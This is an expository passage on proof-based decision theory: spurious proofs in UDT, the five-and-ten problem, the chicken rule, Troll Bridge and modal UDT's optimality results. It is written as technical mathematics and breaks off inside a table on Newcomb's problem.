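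### A proof searcher that misleads its agent

Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten UDT, and Nesov and another researcher asked for a concrete case. Slepnev supplied one under his forum name, as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from a separate program, Q, and checks it before acting:

```
def U():
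    action = A(Q())
    return 5 if action == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
    # the proof must establish two claims, for some a and u:
    #   (i)  A(Q())=a implies U()=u
    #   (ii) A(Q())≠a implies U()<=u
    if proof is valid and establishes (i) and (ii):
        return a
    solve the problem some other way
```

The agent requires a proof that action a yields u and that no other action yields more, which seems like the right requirement. The proof has to refer to the agent's response to that same proof. It cannot contain a full copy of itself, but it can contain the code of Q, a short program that generates it.

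Let X be claims (i) and (ii) for action 1 and utility 5: if the agent returns 1, the world returns 5, and if it returns anything else, the world returns at most 5. Slepnev defined Q as the program that goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, using quining so that Q and X can refer to each other. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent accepts it and returns 1, and the world returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So PA proves that if X is provable, then X. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

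The agent checked the proof, and it was valid. Nesov commented that Q differs from a normal proof search only in rejecting natural proofs, the ones that follow the world's code from an action to its payoff. This biased search still finds a proof because the agent acts on whatever proof the search finds, and that action makes X true. A program that supplies only valid proofs can therefore determine which action the agent takes.

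Slepnev worried more that a proof searcher might go wrong by accident. Suppose U() does a long, complicated computation before it returns 10. The natural proof about action 2 has to follow that computation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch of the program and stays about the same length. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs, which seems a harmless design choice, may then act on the spurious one. If the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action, so a good result does not show that the agent reasoned well.

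The agent with a length limit N is safer because it completes its search before it acts. But a long computation in the world program can make the natural proof longer than any limit chosen in advance. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls the limit a "magic constant", because nothing in the world program determines how large it should be. An agent with no limit has to stop at some proof, and that proof may be spurious.

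### Three meanings of "if"

Slepnev complains that in worlds where the agent takes the 5, it is true that any other action would have caused Santa to appear. The remark sounds absurd because the word "if" has at least three meanings here.

The material conditional is the "if" of elementary logic, and every material conditional about an untaken action is true. A provable implication is a material conditional that PA can prove, which is no protection once PA can prove that the agent does not take the action. The agent wants a counterfactual, a statement of what the world would return if the agent's program returned something else. The three readings give different verdicts on the 10:

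| Reading of "if A()=10, then …" | … U()=10 | … U()=0 |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | true | true |
| Provable implication | provable | provable |
| Counterfactual | true | false |

The table assumes that PA can prove that the agent takes the 5, as in Benson-Tilsen's derivation.

Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover "counterlogicals", their term for conditionals with logically impossible premises. When people ask what would happen if the sun went out, they imagine a situation that is physically strange but logically possible. But a fixed program that returns 5 cannot return 10 in any logically possible situation.

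### Proof length as a test

PA may prove both the genuine implication and the spurious one, so several researchers looked for a feature of the proofs, such as length, that would distinguish them. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader suggested that "P implies Q" is silly if PA has a shorter proof of "not P", or of Q, than of the implication. In the plain five-and-ten problem, looking at short proofs first works, because the proof that taking the 10 yields 10 is only a few lines long.

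Slepnev replied that proof length depends on the formal system. Someone could choose axioms that make some proofs longer than others and so lead the agent into a Löbian trap. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order of the proofs, and he knew of no way to reason about that formally. Demski and Garrabrant add that the test fails in complicated worlds, because the natural proof gets longer as the world becomes harder to predict, while the spurious proof hardly does. Slepnev gave the same reason in 2012. Nesov thought that short proofs capture part of what makes an argument natural, but saw no sense in preferring one proof to another that is only ten symbols longer.

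Scott Garrabrant's version of the idea requires a large gap. He conjectured that if "P implies Q" has a much shorter proof than "P implies not Q", then Q really is what would happen if P were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with the following programs:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0

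def A():
    found = (PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10")
    return 1 if found else 2
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 would yield a utility of 10. Yet PA proves that A()=1 implies U()=0. The proof in PA starts by supposing that A()=1 and U() is not 0.

1. PA is consistent, since otherwise U() would return 0.
2. PA proves that A()=1 implies U()=10, since the agent returns 1 only if it has found this proof.
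3. PA also proves A()=1, because it can confirm that the agent's search succeeds.
4. A consistent PA therefore does not prove that A()=1 implies U()=0. In other words, PA remains consistent if "A()=1 and U() is not 0" is added as an axiom.

So PA together with the supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so PA refutes the supposition. This means PA proves that A()=1 implies U()=0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

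PA cannot prove that A()=1 implies a utility other than 0, so comparing proof lengths always favors the wrong implication. This is also true if the agent's search has a length limit n. The wrong implication then has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n, while every proof of the right one is longer than n.

The explanation given with the counterexample is that step 2 reasons backwards, from the action to the proof search that caused it, and from there to facts about PA. The logic is valid, but an agent that asks what an action would lead to wants to reason from the action to its effects. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly objects to judging a choice by what must be true in the circumstances where the agent would make it.

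*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the test by including the consistency of PA as a premise alongside A()=1. These premises contradict each other, so they imply everything, but some conclusions have longer proofs than others. U()=10 follows almost at once from the code of U(), whereas U()=0 seems to require a proof of Gödel's second theorem. A score based on the ratio of the two proof lengths therefore gives the right answer here, but a further counterexample showed that this version also fails. More elaborate methods still use the idea. For example, *Counterfactual Induction* uses proof length to assign values to statements about impossible worlds.

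### Proofs that ignore the agent's code

The other candidate test is whether a proof uses only the world program and treats A() as an unknown number, as the natural proofs in Newcomb's problem do. Such a proof would hold for any program in the agent's place, so it cannot depend on what this particular agent fails to do. The reader who proposed the length test also suggested that having such a proof might be enough to make an implication genuine, but doubted that every genuine implication has one.

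That doubt was justified. Slepnev objected that the world program doesn't come divided into the agent and everything else, so the agent has to find its own copies. For example, an agent that had to ignore its own code could not recognise the rewritten copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A commenter on cousin_it's 2012 post proposed hiding the source code from the agent and treating its output as a plain variable. Slepnev answered that the agent needs that code even to recognise which statements are about A().

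Such a proof is not always trustworthy either, because it can depend on facts about the agent through the agent's copies. Garrabrant gave an example in reply to a reader whose agent disregards proofs about its own action because it always has a tiny chance of acting otherwise. The agent and a twin with the same code each choose between the 5 and the 10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose PA proves that the twin takes the 5. Then taking the 10 yields 0, and this proof doesn't refer to the agent's own code. The agent can also prove that the twin will match it, so that taking the 10 yields 10. Garrabrant assumed that the agent falls back on the 5 when its proofs conflict, so both programs take the 5. The twin therefore takes the 5 if PA proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this without the supposition. The reader replied that the twin also has a tiny chance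 of acting otherwise, so neither claim about the twin is provable.

People looking at a decision problem from outside can easily tell which implications are genuine, because they have already described the world as a program with a gap where the agent goes. Demski and Garrabrant argue that making this gap is most of the work. An agent inside the world has to find the gap itself, and neither a proof's length nor its subject matter reliably shows where it is.

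## Ways to keep misleading proofs out of the decision

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem depends on PA proving that the agent will not take the ten-dollar bill, and a programmer can design the agent so that PA never proves this. The best-known method is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", under which the agent immediately takes any action that it proves it will not take.

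Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011 and stated it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year, Slepnev posted a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result there. Slepnev wrote up the result in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

### The model with a halting oracle

The agent has three steps and uses the oracle to check what PA proves.

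```
def A():
    for a in actions:                    # 1. the chicken rule
        if PA proves "A()≠a":
            return a
    for a in actions:                    # 2. one utility per action
        find u such that PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
        if there is no such u: give up
        value[a] = u
    return the a with the largest value[a]   # 3. the maximum
```

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) compares the first step with the classic argument that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If there were such a predictor, a program could ask it for a prediction about itself and then do the opposite. Under the chicken rule, the agent likewise does the opposite of what its own theory predicts about it. If PA is sound, it proves nothing false, so it has no proof that rules out any action.

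Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

- **Lemma 1.** PA proves that A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 and that A()=2 implies U()=1,000. Both follow from the code of U() alone.
- **Lemma 2.** PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved that A()=1 implies U()=42. Together with Lemma 1, this would make A()=1 contradictory, so PA would prove A()≠1. The agent would then return 1 in its first step, and PA would have proved something false. A sound theory cannot do that.

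The agent therefore passes the first step, records 1,000,000 and 1,000 in the second, and returns 1. PA cannot prove Lemma 2, so this argument needs a stronger theory.

Slepnev first wrote that a wrong utility would make the theory inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The difference affects what the agent does. Suppose the agent replaces PA with T, which is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent, but it proves that T proves everything, including A()≠1. T therefore proves that the chicken rule fires on the first test and that A() returns 1, so T also proves A()≠2. The oracle correctly reports that T does not prove A()≠1 but does prove A()≠2. The chicken rule then makes the agent return 2, and it leaves with $1,000.

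With a sound theory, the model also gives a meaning to "optimal", which is hard to do in a deterministic world because every claim about what follows from an untaken action is vacuously true. Slepnev defines optimality relative to the agent's theory. If PA proves that some action is optimal, the agent returns it. The definition isn't empty, because PA cannot work out the agent's action by tracing its run. PA would have to confirm each "no" from the oracle, which means proving that some statement has no proof in PA. Proving even one of these would prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do.

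So for every action a, adding the axiom "A()=a" to PA leaves it consistent. Nesov at first thought this might solve a long-standing problem, since it gives a consistent theory of what follows from each action, including the impossible ones. He soon found it less interesting, because replacing A() everywhere in the world with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse would have the same effect, and anyone who can find every instance of A() has already solved the problem.

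The agent gives up if there is some action for which PA doesn't prove any utility. A reader suggested counting such an action as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that the modified agent would run, but he didn't want to call the result optimal, because worlds where PA leaves an action without a proven utility often come from games between unlike players, and he had no good solution for those games.

### Doing without the oracle

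An agent without an oracle only has to keep its action unpredictable until it has decided. Nesov showed how to do this when the programmer knows a length L such that the intended proof for each action has at most L symbols. If a spurious proof of at most that length also existed, combining it with the intended one would prove, in a little over 2L symbols, that the agent doesn't take the action. So the agent first searches for such refutations up to slightly more than 2L symbols, and takes any action it finds refuted. If it finds none, it searches for proofs of what each action implies, up to length L. If L is 1,000, a first search up to perhaps 2,100 symbols would be enough.

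One reader objected that the length of the first search is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could lengthen the proofs that L has to cover. Nesov replied that L must still be an upper bound after the increase. This holds in Newcomb's problem because the intended proofs do not rely on the code of A().

Slepnev's version from later in March 2012 finds L for itself:

1. Search for action-outcome implications until there is at least one for every action. Let L be the length of the longest proof found.
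2. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that the agent does not take some action. If there is one, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility from step 1.

Suppose the world returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and step 1 finds a spurious proof that A()=2 implies U()=0. Any such proof has to state what it proves about the world, so L is probably greater than the length of U()'s code. The intended proof, that A()=2 implies U()=10, takes only a few steps through that code, so it is far shorter than 10^L. Together, the two proofs give a short refutation of A()=2. Step 2 finds this refutation and the agent returns 2, so PA has proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, step 1 therefore finds only the intended proofs, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 10.

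Nesov described this agent as taking the first argument it finds and then defending it against close competition. A reader asked why the second search has to go so far, when L + 1 would already cover any refutation as short as the proofs in step 1. Nesov answered that, with that limit, two conflicting proofs might have lengths L and L + 10, and such a small difference is no reason to trust the shorter one. Slepnev thought that L + 1 should work in practice. He chose a fast-growing function mainly because it makes the agent's behaviour easier to prove.

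The method fails when the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one. If L is 1,000, the intended proof would have to be longer than about 10^1,000 symbols for this to happen, but a short world program can specify a computation that long. Slepnev had not found such a world, but he expected that someone could construct one. Replacing U() with an equivalent program may also break the guarantee. He accepted this because programs count as equivalent if they return the same value, even if they pose quite different decisions.

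Nobody knows exactly how early a Löbian proof can appear. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a version of the question as an open problem: if a proof of "□P implies P" has k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of P need? An upper bound would show how far a search can go before it is certain to include such a proof.

Another writer rediscovered the rule in 2023 and published it as *Threatening to do the impossible*. For each action, this agent reads proofs in order of length until it finds a utility, and takes the action immediately if it finds a refutation first. This means that, if PA is consistent, every refutation of an action is longer than the shortest proof of a utility for it. So the agent never relies on an implication that PA could prove only by first refuting the action. A shorter spurious proof that doesn't first refute the action could still mislead it, and the post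 suggests searching further for refutations, for example by another 100 steps. This protects the agent much less than a search up to 10^L.

### How the order of the questions settles the choice

Benson-Tilsen worked out how the oracle agent from his five-and-ten derivation behaves in general. This agent has no chicken rule. For each action, it goes through a list of utilities and records the first one that PA proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The world is fair and transparent, so PA proves the true utility of each action.

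The agent can record only one of two numbers for an action, either its true utility or the first utility on the agent's list. If PA proves any utility other than the true one, it also proves that the agent doesn't take the action, as in Lemma 2. The first question on the list then gets a "yes", so the agent records the first utility.

Action A dominates action B if A's true utility and the first utility on A's list are both higher than the first utility on B's list. According to the theorem, the agent takes the action that dominates every better action and that no worse action dominates. Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one such action always exists. Apart from the rule for breaking ties, nothing else about the lists affects the choice.

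If the agent has two actions, it takes the worse one exactly when that action dominates the better one. Suppose action 1 yields 4, action 2 yields 9, and 12 is the highest utility any world can return.

| First utility tested for action 1 | First utility tested for action 2 | Action taken | Utility received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 9 |

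The first row is the five-and-ten problem with other numbers. PA refutes action 2, so the agent records 2 for that action and takes action 1. In the second row, PA refutes action 1 instead, and the agent records a false 0 for it, which does no harm. The third row shows that starting at the top for only one action can be a mistake.

When both lists start with 12, the agent would record 12 for either action if PA refuted it. The agent would then take an action for which it had recorded 12, and because PA is sound, that action would have to yield 12. But no action in this world yields 12, so PA refutes neither action and the agent records 4 and 9.

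Benson-Tilsen concludes that an agent of this kind, given only the actions and the possible utilities, can guarantee the best result in every world only by testing the highest possible utility first for every action. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, because an action the agent has proved it won't take becomes the one that looks best. For a similar reason, the version in provability logic, which tries outcomes from best to worst, needs no explicit chicken rule. The theorem covers only agents that work through fixed lists, so it does not show that every repair must resemble the chicken rule.

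### Does the rule sabotage the agent?

Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with the rule because it seems to make the agent deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge. Nesov's 2012 post contains a partial answer. The rule prevents only unconditional predictions, such as "the agent cooperates". The conditional predictions that the agent needs in order to choose, such as "if the agent cooperates, its opponent cooperates", can still be provable. In the discussion, Nesov suggested that controlling an event may mean being able to predict it given one's own action, but not otherwise. Benson-Tilsen suspected that some loss of self-knowledge may be unavoidable for an agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs.

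He also left open whether an agent would delete the rule from its own code. From outside, keeping the rule seems harmless, since it never fires if the theory is sound. But the agent may be unable to establish that keeping it is worthwhile. Suppose the agent must use proofs in PA to choose which of two successors will face the five-and-ten problem. One has the rule, and the other lacks it and tests utilities in the bad order. PA proves that the successor without the rule takes the 5. PA cannot prove that the successor with the rule takes the 10, because it would then also prove that this successor doesn't take the 5, and the rule would make the successor take the 5. A stronger theory that proves PA sound can prove that the successor with the rule takes the 10.

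The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory* (Pruss, 2026) shows that perfectly rational agents in general share evidential decision theory's difficulty with options of probability zero.

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that the rule looks for the wrong proofs. Imagine an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From brain scans, it might prove that it will picture only 5 before it proves anything about its choice. But if it chose 10, it would picture 10. Assuming that it chooses 10 therefore leads to a contradiction, from which any utility follows. The objection has less force against an agent with an oracle, because a theory that derives a contradiction from "the agent chooses 10" also proves that the agent does not choose 10, which triggers the rule. A search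 that stops early could still miss that step. The post's broader complaint is harder to answer: the rule is a hack that blocks one kind of contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals.

### Reasoning about an inconsistent PA

A critic showed in 2013 that even the order in which an agent tests actions for the chicken rule can matter. Two oracle agents, A and B, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They are identical except that A first checks whether PA proves that A does not defect, while B first checks whether PA proves that B does not cooperate. Each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself.

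The theory T from earlier is PA plus "PA is inconsistent". An inconsistent PA proves everything, so T proves that each agent's first question gets a "yes", and therefore that A defects, B cooperates and A gets 3. Since T includes PA and is consistent, PA can't prove that A's defection leads to any utility other than 3. By the same reasoning, 0 is the only utility that PA can prove for B's cooperation.

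Suppose A finds a utility for each action. It must have recorded 3 for defecting, so it defects, and the 3 is correct only if B cooperates. But B would cooperate only if the best utility it had recorded were 0, and defecting always gives at least 1. So B does not cooperate, which means A cannot have found a utility for each action, and it gives up.

One commenter proposed that each agent instead go through all theorems of PA in order and act on the first refutation it finds. The critic replied that this helps only if PA can prove that the two agents' searches would reach matching refutations first. More generally, for the first action an agent tests, PA can prove no utility except the one the action would earn if PA were inconsistent.

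*Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, turns this into a story about a single agent. The agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay where it is for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so crossing would be safe. Take the oracle agent above, and let it test crossing first. The following reasoning takes place in PA:

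1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent did not cross because crossing had the higher recorded utility, since it recorded −10 for crossing and 0 for staying.
3. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, which means PA proves that it does not cross.
4. PA can also check that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves both that it crosses and that it does not.
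5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent does not cross.

The post objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. It does not object to the agent's staying, because the agent cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. It compares the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, since the agent treats its own action as an observation and counts the bad news in it as a reason not to act. One reader argued that the reasoning is sane because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. The reply was that someone considering an unusual chess move should work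 out where it leads before concluding that only a mad player would make it.

The post concludes that the chicken rule blocks the common spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem but exposes the agent to a rarer Löbian proof that depends on the rule itself. It also extends the argument to agents that use probabilities, where refusing to cross is a clearer mistake because the agent could have weighed a small risk against a large gain. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that one easy way to get the agent across the bridge is to give it a separate notion of what its action would cause, physically or logically. But there is no agreed account of logical causation.

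### Later proposals

Some later proposals try to avoid spurious proofs without a chicken rule. In *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, from 2018, the agent looks for every function f such that PA proves U() = f(A()). It scores each action by the highest value that any of these functions assigns to it, then takes the action with the highest score. A spurious f may assign 0 to taking the 10, but the true f assigns 10, so that action scores at least 10. The agent would take the 5 only if some proved f assigned at least 10 to it, and that f would be wrong about the action the agent actually took.

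Slepnev asked when this search should stop. The old problem returns if the search stops at the first f, and he thought nobody knew whether it also returns if the search stops at a fixed length. To find every f, the agent needs an oracle, and Slepnev said this reinvents his 2011 model. The proposer answered that the new version has no chicken rule, and Slepnev agreed that researchers had since found the rule unnecessary.

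Another common suggestion is to add randomness. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader proposed that proofs should assume a small chance that a program acting at random has replaced the agent, so that no action would be impossible. Slepnev replied that this solves Newcomb's problem only if the agent and the predictor's copy of it are always replaced together. If the replacements are independent, the copy's behaviour no longer depends on the agent's action, and the agent takes both boxes as a causal decision theorist would. Slepnev considered shared randomness unrealistic for separate players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He also wanted an exact definition of optimising that did not depend on the agent's fuzzy judgement about which things in the world count as agents.

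*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* passes the agent to the world program as an explicit parameter. To evaluate taking the 10, the agent builds a modified version of itself that always takes the 10 in this situation, then proves what the world returns for that version. These proofs are about a program that returns a constant, so the argument from Löb's theorem that produces misleading proofs doesn't apply. A commenter agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem but called it "basically CDT" (causal decision theory) and doubted that it would handle the harder problems that motivated proof-based UDT. The proposer replied that the aim was only to make the simplest decisions work, and hoped to extend the method to UDT.

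The method has a drawback when other programs can read the agent's code. Suppose the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only if its cooperation makes the agent cooperate. The agent evaluates cooperation by considering a version of itself that always cooperates, and the opponent would defect against that version. The agent therefore expects the opponent to defect whatever it does, so it defects too. The proposer acknowledged this, and the follow-up, *A rephrasing of and footnote to an embedded agency proposal*, adds that the result depends heavily on the opponent's decision theory. The proposal works as intended only if other programs treat an agent that decides to cooperate the same as one that committed to cooperating in advance.

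## The version written in provability logic

Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the five or the ten depending on the order of its questions, and working out which one requires a careful derivation by hand. In 2014 Slepnev proposed making such calculations routine by rewriting the halting-oracle agent as a formula of provability logic. Benja Fallenstein developed the idea into modal UDT over the following months and proved most of the main results about it.

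Provability logic, which logicians have studied since the early 1970s, is ordinary propositional logic plus the provability box □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that provability in a fixed theory has a single, unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge, which other modal logics study. The language is too small to express most of arithmetic, but the logic fully captures how the box behaves. *A primer on provability logic* gives the two theorems that establish this, which together imply that the logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form.

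### Agents and problems as formulas

In modal UDT, the agent consists of one formula for each action (such as "the agent takes action 1"), and the world program consists of one formula for each outcome. PA proves that exactly one formula in each group is true. The outcomes need only be ranked, not given numerical utilities. The agent searches them from best to worst, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent did in the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. For each outcome, it goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no such action for any outcome, it takes a default action.

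The agent reasons about the world program but never runs it, so its formulas mention U() only inside boxes. Logicians call such formulas fully modalized. The world program can mention the agent's action either outside a box, which corresponds to running the agent, or inside a box, which corresponds to searching for proofs about the agent.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* describes how to translate a program into a formula. One writes the program so that it uses the oracle only to check whether simple statements are provable, then reads off a fully modalized formula that its output must satisfy. Any formula that satisfies the same condition without referring to the program is equivalent to the program's output.

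Slepnev's smallest example has one yes-or-no action A and one outcome O, with A defined by

A if and only if □(A implies O).

The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting leads to O. If O is the same statement as A, the agent acts. If O is "not A", then A is equivalent to □(0 = 1), which is false, so the agent does not act. It brings about O in both cases, although its definition does not specify whether acting is good or bad.

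### One solution, computed world by world

These definitions are circular, because A refers to O and O refers back to A. A circular definition can have no solution, as with "p if and only if not p", or be satisfied by anything, as with "p if and only if p". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) relies on two theorems that exclude both failures when every p on the right-hand side is inside a box. The modal fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution that does not mention p, and the uniqueness theorem guarantees that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Both extend to several formulas that refer to one another, so modal UDT has a definite action in every modal decision problem.

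The solution can be computed on a chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. These are stages in the calculation and are unrelated to the world program U(). □S is true at world n if S is true at every world below n. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement counts as provable there, even 0 = 1. At world 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent.

If p occurs only inside boxes, its value at each world depends only on lower worlds. Its values can therefore be worked out from world 0 upwards, with exactly one possible value at each step, which is the intuition behind both theorems. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* applies this method to Gödel's sentence, "p if and only if not □p". At world 0, □p is true, so p is false. At every later world, □p is false because p is false at world 0, so p is true. "PA is consistent" is also false at world 0 and true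 at every later world, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

The calculation always settles. Every box is true at world 0, and once a box becomes false it stays false, because the world where the formula inside it failed is still lower in the chain. If no box changes from one world to the next, nothing changes afterwards, so a system of formulas with k boxes settles by world k at the latest. If PA is sound, the settled value is the true one, since the early worlds differ from reality in that some false statements count as provable there.

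A computer can evaluate a modal agent in a particular problem in polynomial time, because it needs only one short table. But the general problem of deciding whether provability logic proves a given formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### The 5-or-10 problem, world by world

Suppose the agent chooses between $5 and $10, with $10 as the best outcome, and tests the poorer action first. It first checks whether PA proves that taking the $5 yields $10, then whether PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10. PA can always prove the second statement from the code of U() alone, so the agent never checks whether an action yields $5.

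| World | Does taking the 5 provably yield 10? | Does taking the 10 provably yield 10? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | takes the 5 |
| 1 | no | yes | takes the 10 |
| 2 and later | no | yes | takes the 10 |

At world 0 the answer to every question is yes, so the agent acts on the first one and takes the 5. It receives 5, so "taking the 5 yields 10" is false at world 0. That implication is then not provable from world 1 onwards, so the agent moves on to its second question and takes the 10. The table's entries no longer change from there, so the agent really does take the 10.

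World 0 has the same effect as the chicken rule. PA "proves" there that the agent won't take the 5, so it also "proves" that taking the 5 leads to the best outcome, and the agent takes it.

If the agent instead tests the 10 first, it takes the 10 at every world. PA therefore proves that it takes the 10, and also proves the spurious implication that taking the 5 yields 10. This implication is harmless because the agent has already acted. As a reader of Slepnev's proposal put it, the agent is guaranteed either to get the best outcome on its list or to find no spurious proofs.

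The same method shows why Benson-Tilsen's bad search order fails. That agent first checks whether taking the 5 yields 5 and whether taking the 10 yields 0. Both checks succeed at world 0, so it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. At world 1 the claim that taking the 10 yields 0 still has no counterexample, because the agent did not take the 10 at world 0. It takes the 5 again, and the same happens at every later world.

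### The optimality theorem

A modal decision problem is *provably extensional* if provability logic can prove that it is fair, meaning that the outcome depends only on the action. Fallenstein's main theorem is that for every such problem there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus the axiom φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get.

The simplest choice of φ lists the outcome that each action really leads to: "a program that always takes action 1 gets outcome 3, a program that always takes action 2 gets outcome 1", and so on. Let action i be the first action on the agent's list that leads to the best attainable outcome, j. The proof has two parts.

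1. PA plus φ proves that if the agent takes action i, it gets outcome j. By extensionality, an agent that takes action i gets whatever a program that always takes action i would get, and φ states that this is j. So the search stops at this pair or earlier.
2. Suppose the search stops earlier, at some other action and outcome. PA plus φ is sound, so, as in Newcomb's problem, the agent gets the outcome it proved, which is at least as good as j.

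This φ makes the theorem seem trivial, because the axiom already contains the answers the agent needs. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the agent can do with much less. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For every provably extensional problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome with PA+n for all sufficiently large n.

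The chain of worlds shows why consistency axioms are enough. A theorem of PA+n only has to hold at worlds n and above, so the agent can ignore the first n worlds. The outcome of each constant program settles after finitely many worlds. Once n is past that point, PA+n proves the true outcome of every action.

For example, suppose action 1 leads to a good outcome if PA is consistent, action 2 leads to it if PA is inconsistent, and the other combinations are bad. With PA alone, the agent takes action 1 at world 0 and gets the bad outcome because PA is inconsistent there. At world 1, it takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome because PA is consistent there. Each action now has a counterexample, so the agent has no proof that either one leads to the good outcome and can take the wrong one. PA+1 rules out world 0, so the agent proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome and takes it.

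Paul Christiano suggested a version that compares modal UDT with any rival modal decision theory on any provably extensional problem. If modal UDT's formal theory can prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets, then modal UDT does at least as well. This is because the rival's action and outcome form one of the pairs that modal UDT can prove, so its search stops at that pair or at one that is at least as good. Fallenstein proved this version in detail and also checked that the main theorem should hold for an agent with an explicit chicken rule.

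### "Evil" problems

In the theorem, the axioms can depend on the problem, and no single set is enough for all problems. The LessWrong writer drnickbone had argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein turned this argument into a theorem about modal decision theories.

Given a decision theory T, the "evil" problem for T gives the second-best outcome to any agent that takes the action T would take in this same problem, and the best outcome to any agent that takes a different action. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always returns some other action gets the best. The problem is nevertheless provably extensional, because it contains T's action as a fixed formula and its outcome depends only on whether the actual agent's action matches T's.

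Modal UDT with plain PA is an example. Suppose there are two actions and two outcomes, and the agent tests action 1 first. It takes action 1 at world 0, action 2 at world 1 and action 1 at every later world. It gets the worse outcome each time, since it always matches itself. A program that always returns 2 gets the better outcome, and so does modal UDT with PA+2. The PA+2 agent disregards worlds 0 and 1, so it can prove that the plain version takes action 1 and that action 2 therefore leads to the better outcome. But the PA+2 agent has an evil problem of its own, which a stronger version can solve, and so on without end.

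It is debatable how much of a defect this is. One commenter on drnickbone's kind of problem argued that the winning agent does better only because it is allowed to think for longer, not because it is wiser, and that the loser would do equally well if told what the winner had worked out. Christiano's version of the theorem makes this precise by showing that modal UDT matches any rival whose behaviour it can prove.

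Fallenstein raised a different defence, which is that T could not have done better by returning something else, because the evil problem would have predicted that output too and given T the second-best outcome. The problem looks damning when one asks what would happen if another program replaced the agent. An agent that compares only its own possible outputs has good reason to care less about evil problems, but the optimality theorem compares the agent with other programs.

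### When another agent reasons about this one

The theorem also fails when the world program is not provably extensional, and no stronger theory can fix this. Provable extensionality is easy to establish if the program mentions the agent's action only outside boxes, as when it simply runs the agent. If the program contains a predictor that searches for proofs about the agent, the action appears inside a box, and two agents that take the same action may get different outcomes.

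Suppose a predictor puts the million in the box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. A program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. A program that takes one box if PA is consistent, and two otherwise, also takes one box but gets no million. PA cannot prove that this second program will take one box, since that would amount to proving PA consistent.

In early 2015 Fallenstein and Soares wrote a program that evaluates modal UDT and ran it on this version of Newcomb's problem. It returned the agent's default action, whatever that was. They had earlier "proved" a different result on a whiteboard, and when they went back over the proof they found a mistake in it. The chain of worlds gives the program's answer for an agent that tests one box before two:

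| World | First claim that counts as provable | Boxes taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box yields $1,001,000 | one | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two boxes yield $1,001,000 | two | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two boxes yield $1,001,000 | two | $1,000 |
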